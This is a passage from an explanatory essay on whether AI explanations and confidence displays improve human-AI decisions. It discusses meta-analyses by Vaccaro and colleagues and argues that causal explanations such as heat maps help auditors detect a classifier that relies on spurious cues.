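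An explanation that cites a clue gives evidence for the answer, whether or not the clue led the agent to it. The study therefore has little bearing on causal explanations, but it does show how evidence can mislead. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each one predicted whether the AI was right and which explanation the team chose. The best predictor of a right answer, with an accuracy of 76%, was a high rating from the language model GPT-4o for how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question. The best predictor of the team's choice, with an accuracy of 70%, was whether the explanation contained quotation marks, which are only a weak sign that an answer is right. Citing clues was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both.

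All these results are observational. Agents that cited clues may also have been better at the quiz, so teams might have switched just as often without the citations. An experiment could settle this by showing some teams the same correct answer with the clue removed from its explanation.

### What the meta-analyses can separate

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

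People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The analysis also compared results from experiments with and without each kind of display, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown | 0.62 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
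| No explanation | 0.65 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| Confidence shown | 0.59 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) |
| No confidence | 0.66 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |

None of these differences was significant. Showing confidence looks helpful in the right-hand column and slightly harmful in the left-hand one, which suggests that the experiments that showed it differed in other ways, such as how good their AI systems were. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers pay less attention to explanations and confidence, and more to the kind of task and who does which part of it.

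That advice is stronger than the figures support. The analysis recorded only whether an explanation was present, so a heat map, a counterfactual and a similar past case were counted as the same. It also recorded whether people saw confidence, but not whether that confidence was calibrated. The outcome measured was overall performance, which can stay flat while trust calibration improves, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' study.

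Whether people or the AI were better alone made a much larger difference. When people were better, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same set-up for different tasks and sometimes told people how accurate the AI was on the type of case in front of them. For birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. For fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. People who are good at a task may also be better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

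In *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis covering only generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

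This could mean that language models' explanations, which often contain evidence, are more useful than the attributions common in older studies. But the gain over people alone would also rise if explanations made people accept more of a strong AI's advice, right or wrong. The researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Neither meta-analysis separates causal from epistemic explanations, so they don't show which kind works better.

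### The case for causal explanations

The experiments above mostly tested whether people made better decisions about individual cases with a system that worked roughly as intended. Causal explanations are more useful when the system has a fault. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which explanations helped reveal that an image classifier treated snow as a sign of a husky. Such a classifier could be confident, calibrated and usually right as long as the huskies in its pictures stood in snow.

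A causal explanation can reveal this kind of fault before it causes errors. Of the auditor's 100 pneumonia reports, 70 responded to a white patch (63 correct) and 30 to the hospital's printed label (19 correct), so the system's 82% confidence is calibrated at that hospital. Suppose another hospital buys the system. There, the label is unrelated to pneumonia, and 30% of patients have the disease. If the label still prompts 30 of every 100 reports, only about nine of those will be correct, and the system will be right on 72 reports out of 100 while still displaying 82%. The new hospital could discover the problem by following up its patients, but a developer who had studied the heat maps could have predicted it.

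Developers also need to know how a model will respond to new inputs. Dorsch and Moll describe an experiment by Hase and Bansal in which students with some training in computing or statistics predicted a model's outputs on tabular data better with LIME scores than with most other explanations. Predicting outputs is a different skill from knowing whether they are true, and this difference may explain why attributions do well in some studies and badly in others.

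Another reason people who contest a decision need causal explanations is that an accurate prediction can still be unfair. If a benefits agency tells an applicant that its system was 95% confident, the applicant has nothing to dispute. Learning that the system would have approved the same claim from a different neighbourhood would give the applicant grounds for a complaint, even if the claim was invalid. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Dodge and colleagues on models that discriminate. In that research, explanations that showed the few features whose change would reverse the prediction alarmed people more than lists of every feature's contribution, and better helped them tell unfair models from fair ones.

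A doctor may sometimes catch a wrong basis in a single case too. Confidence can't reveal the mistake if the system calculates it from the same misleading pixels. But the doctor will notice only if the basis looks wrong. Colour over a printed label does, but marital status seemed a good reason to predict a high income in cases where the model was close to guessing. Many mistaken diagnoses will also seem well founded because they rest on a real patch that has some other cause.

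For that reason, heat maps are likely to be more useful to an auditor with hundreds of films than to a doctor with one. The auditor can find out what the system responds to, count how often each kind of report is right, and give the results to the developers. If the developers can't remove the fault at once, they can have the system show 63% when it has responded to the label and 90% when it has responded to a patch. The doctor then benefits from the causal analysis through a confidence figure, without having to interpret a map.
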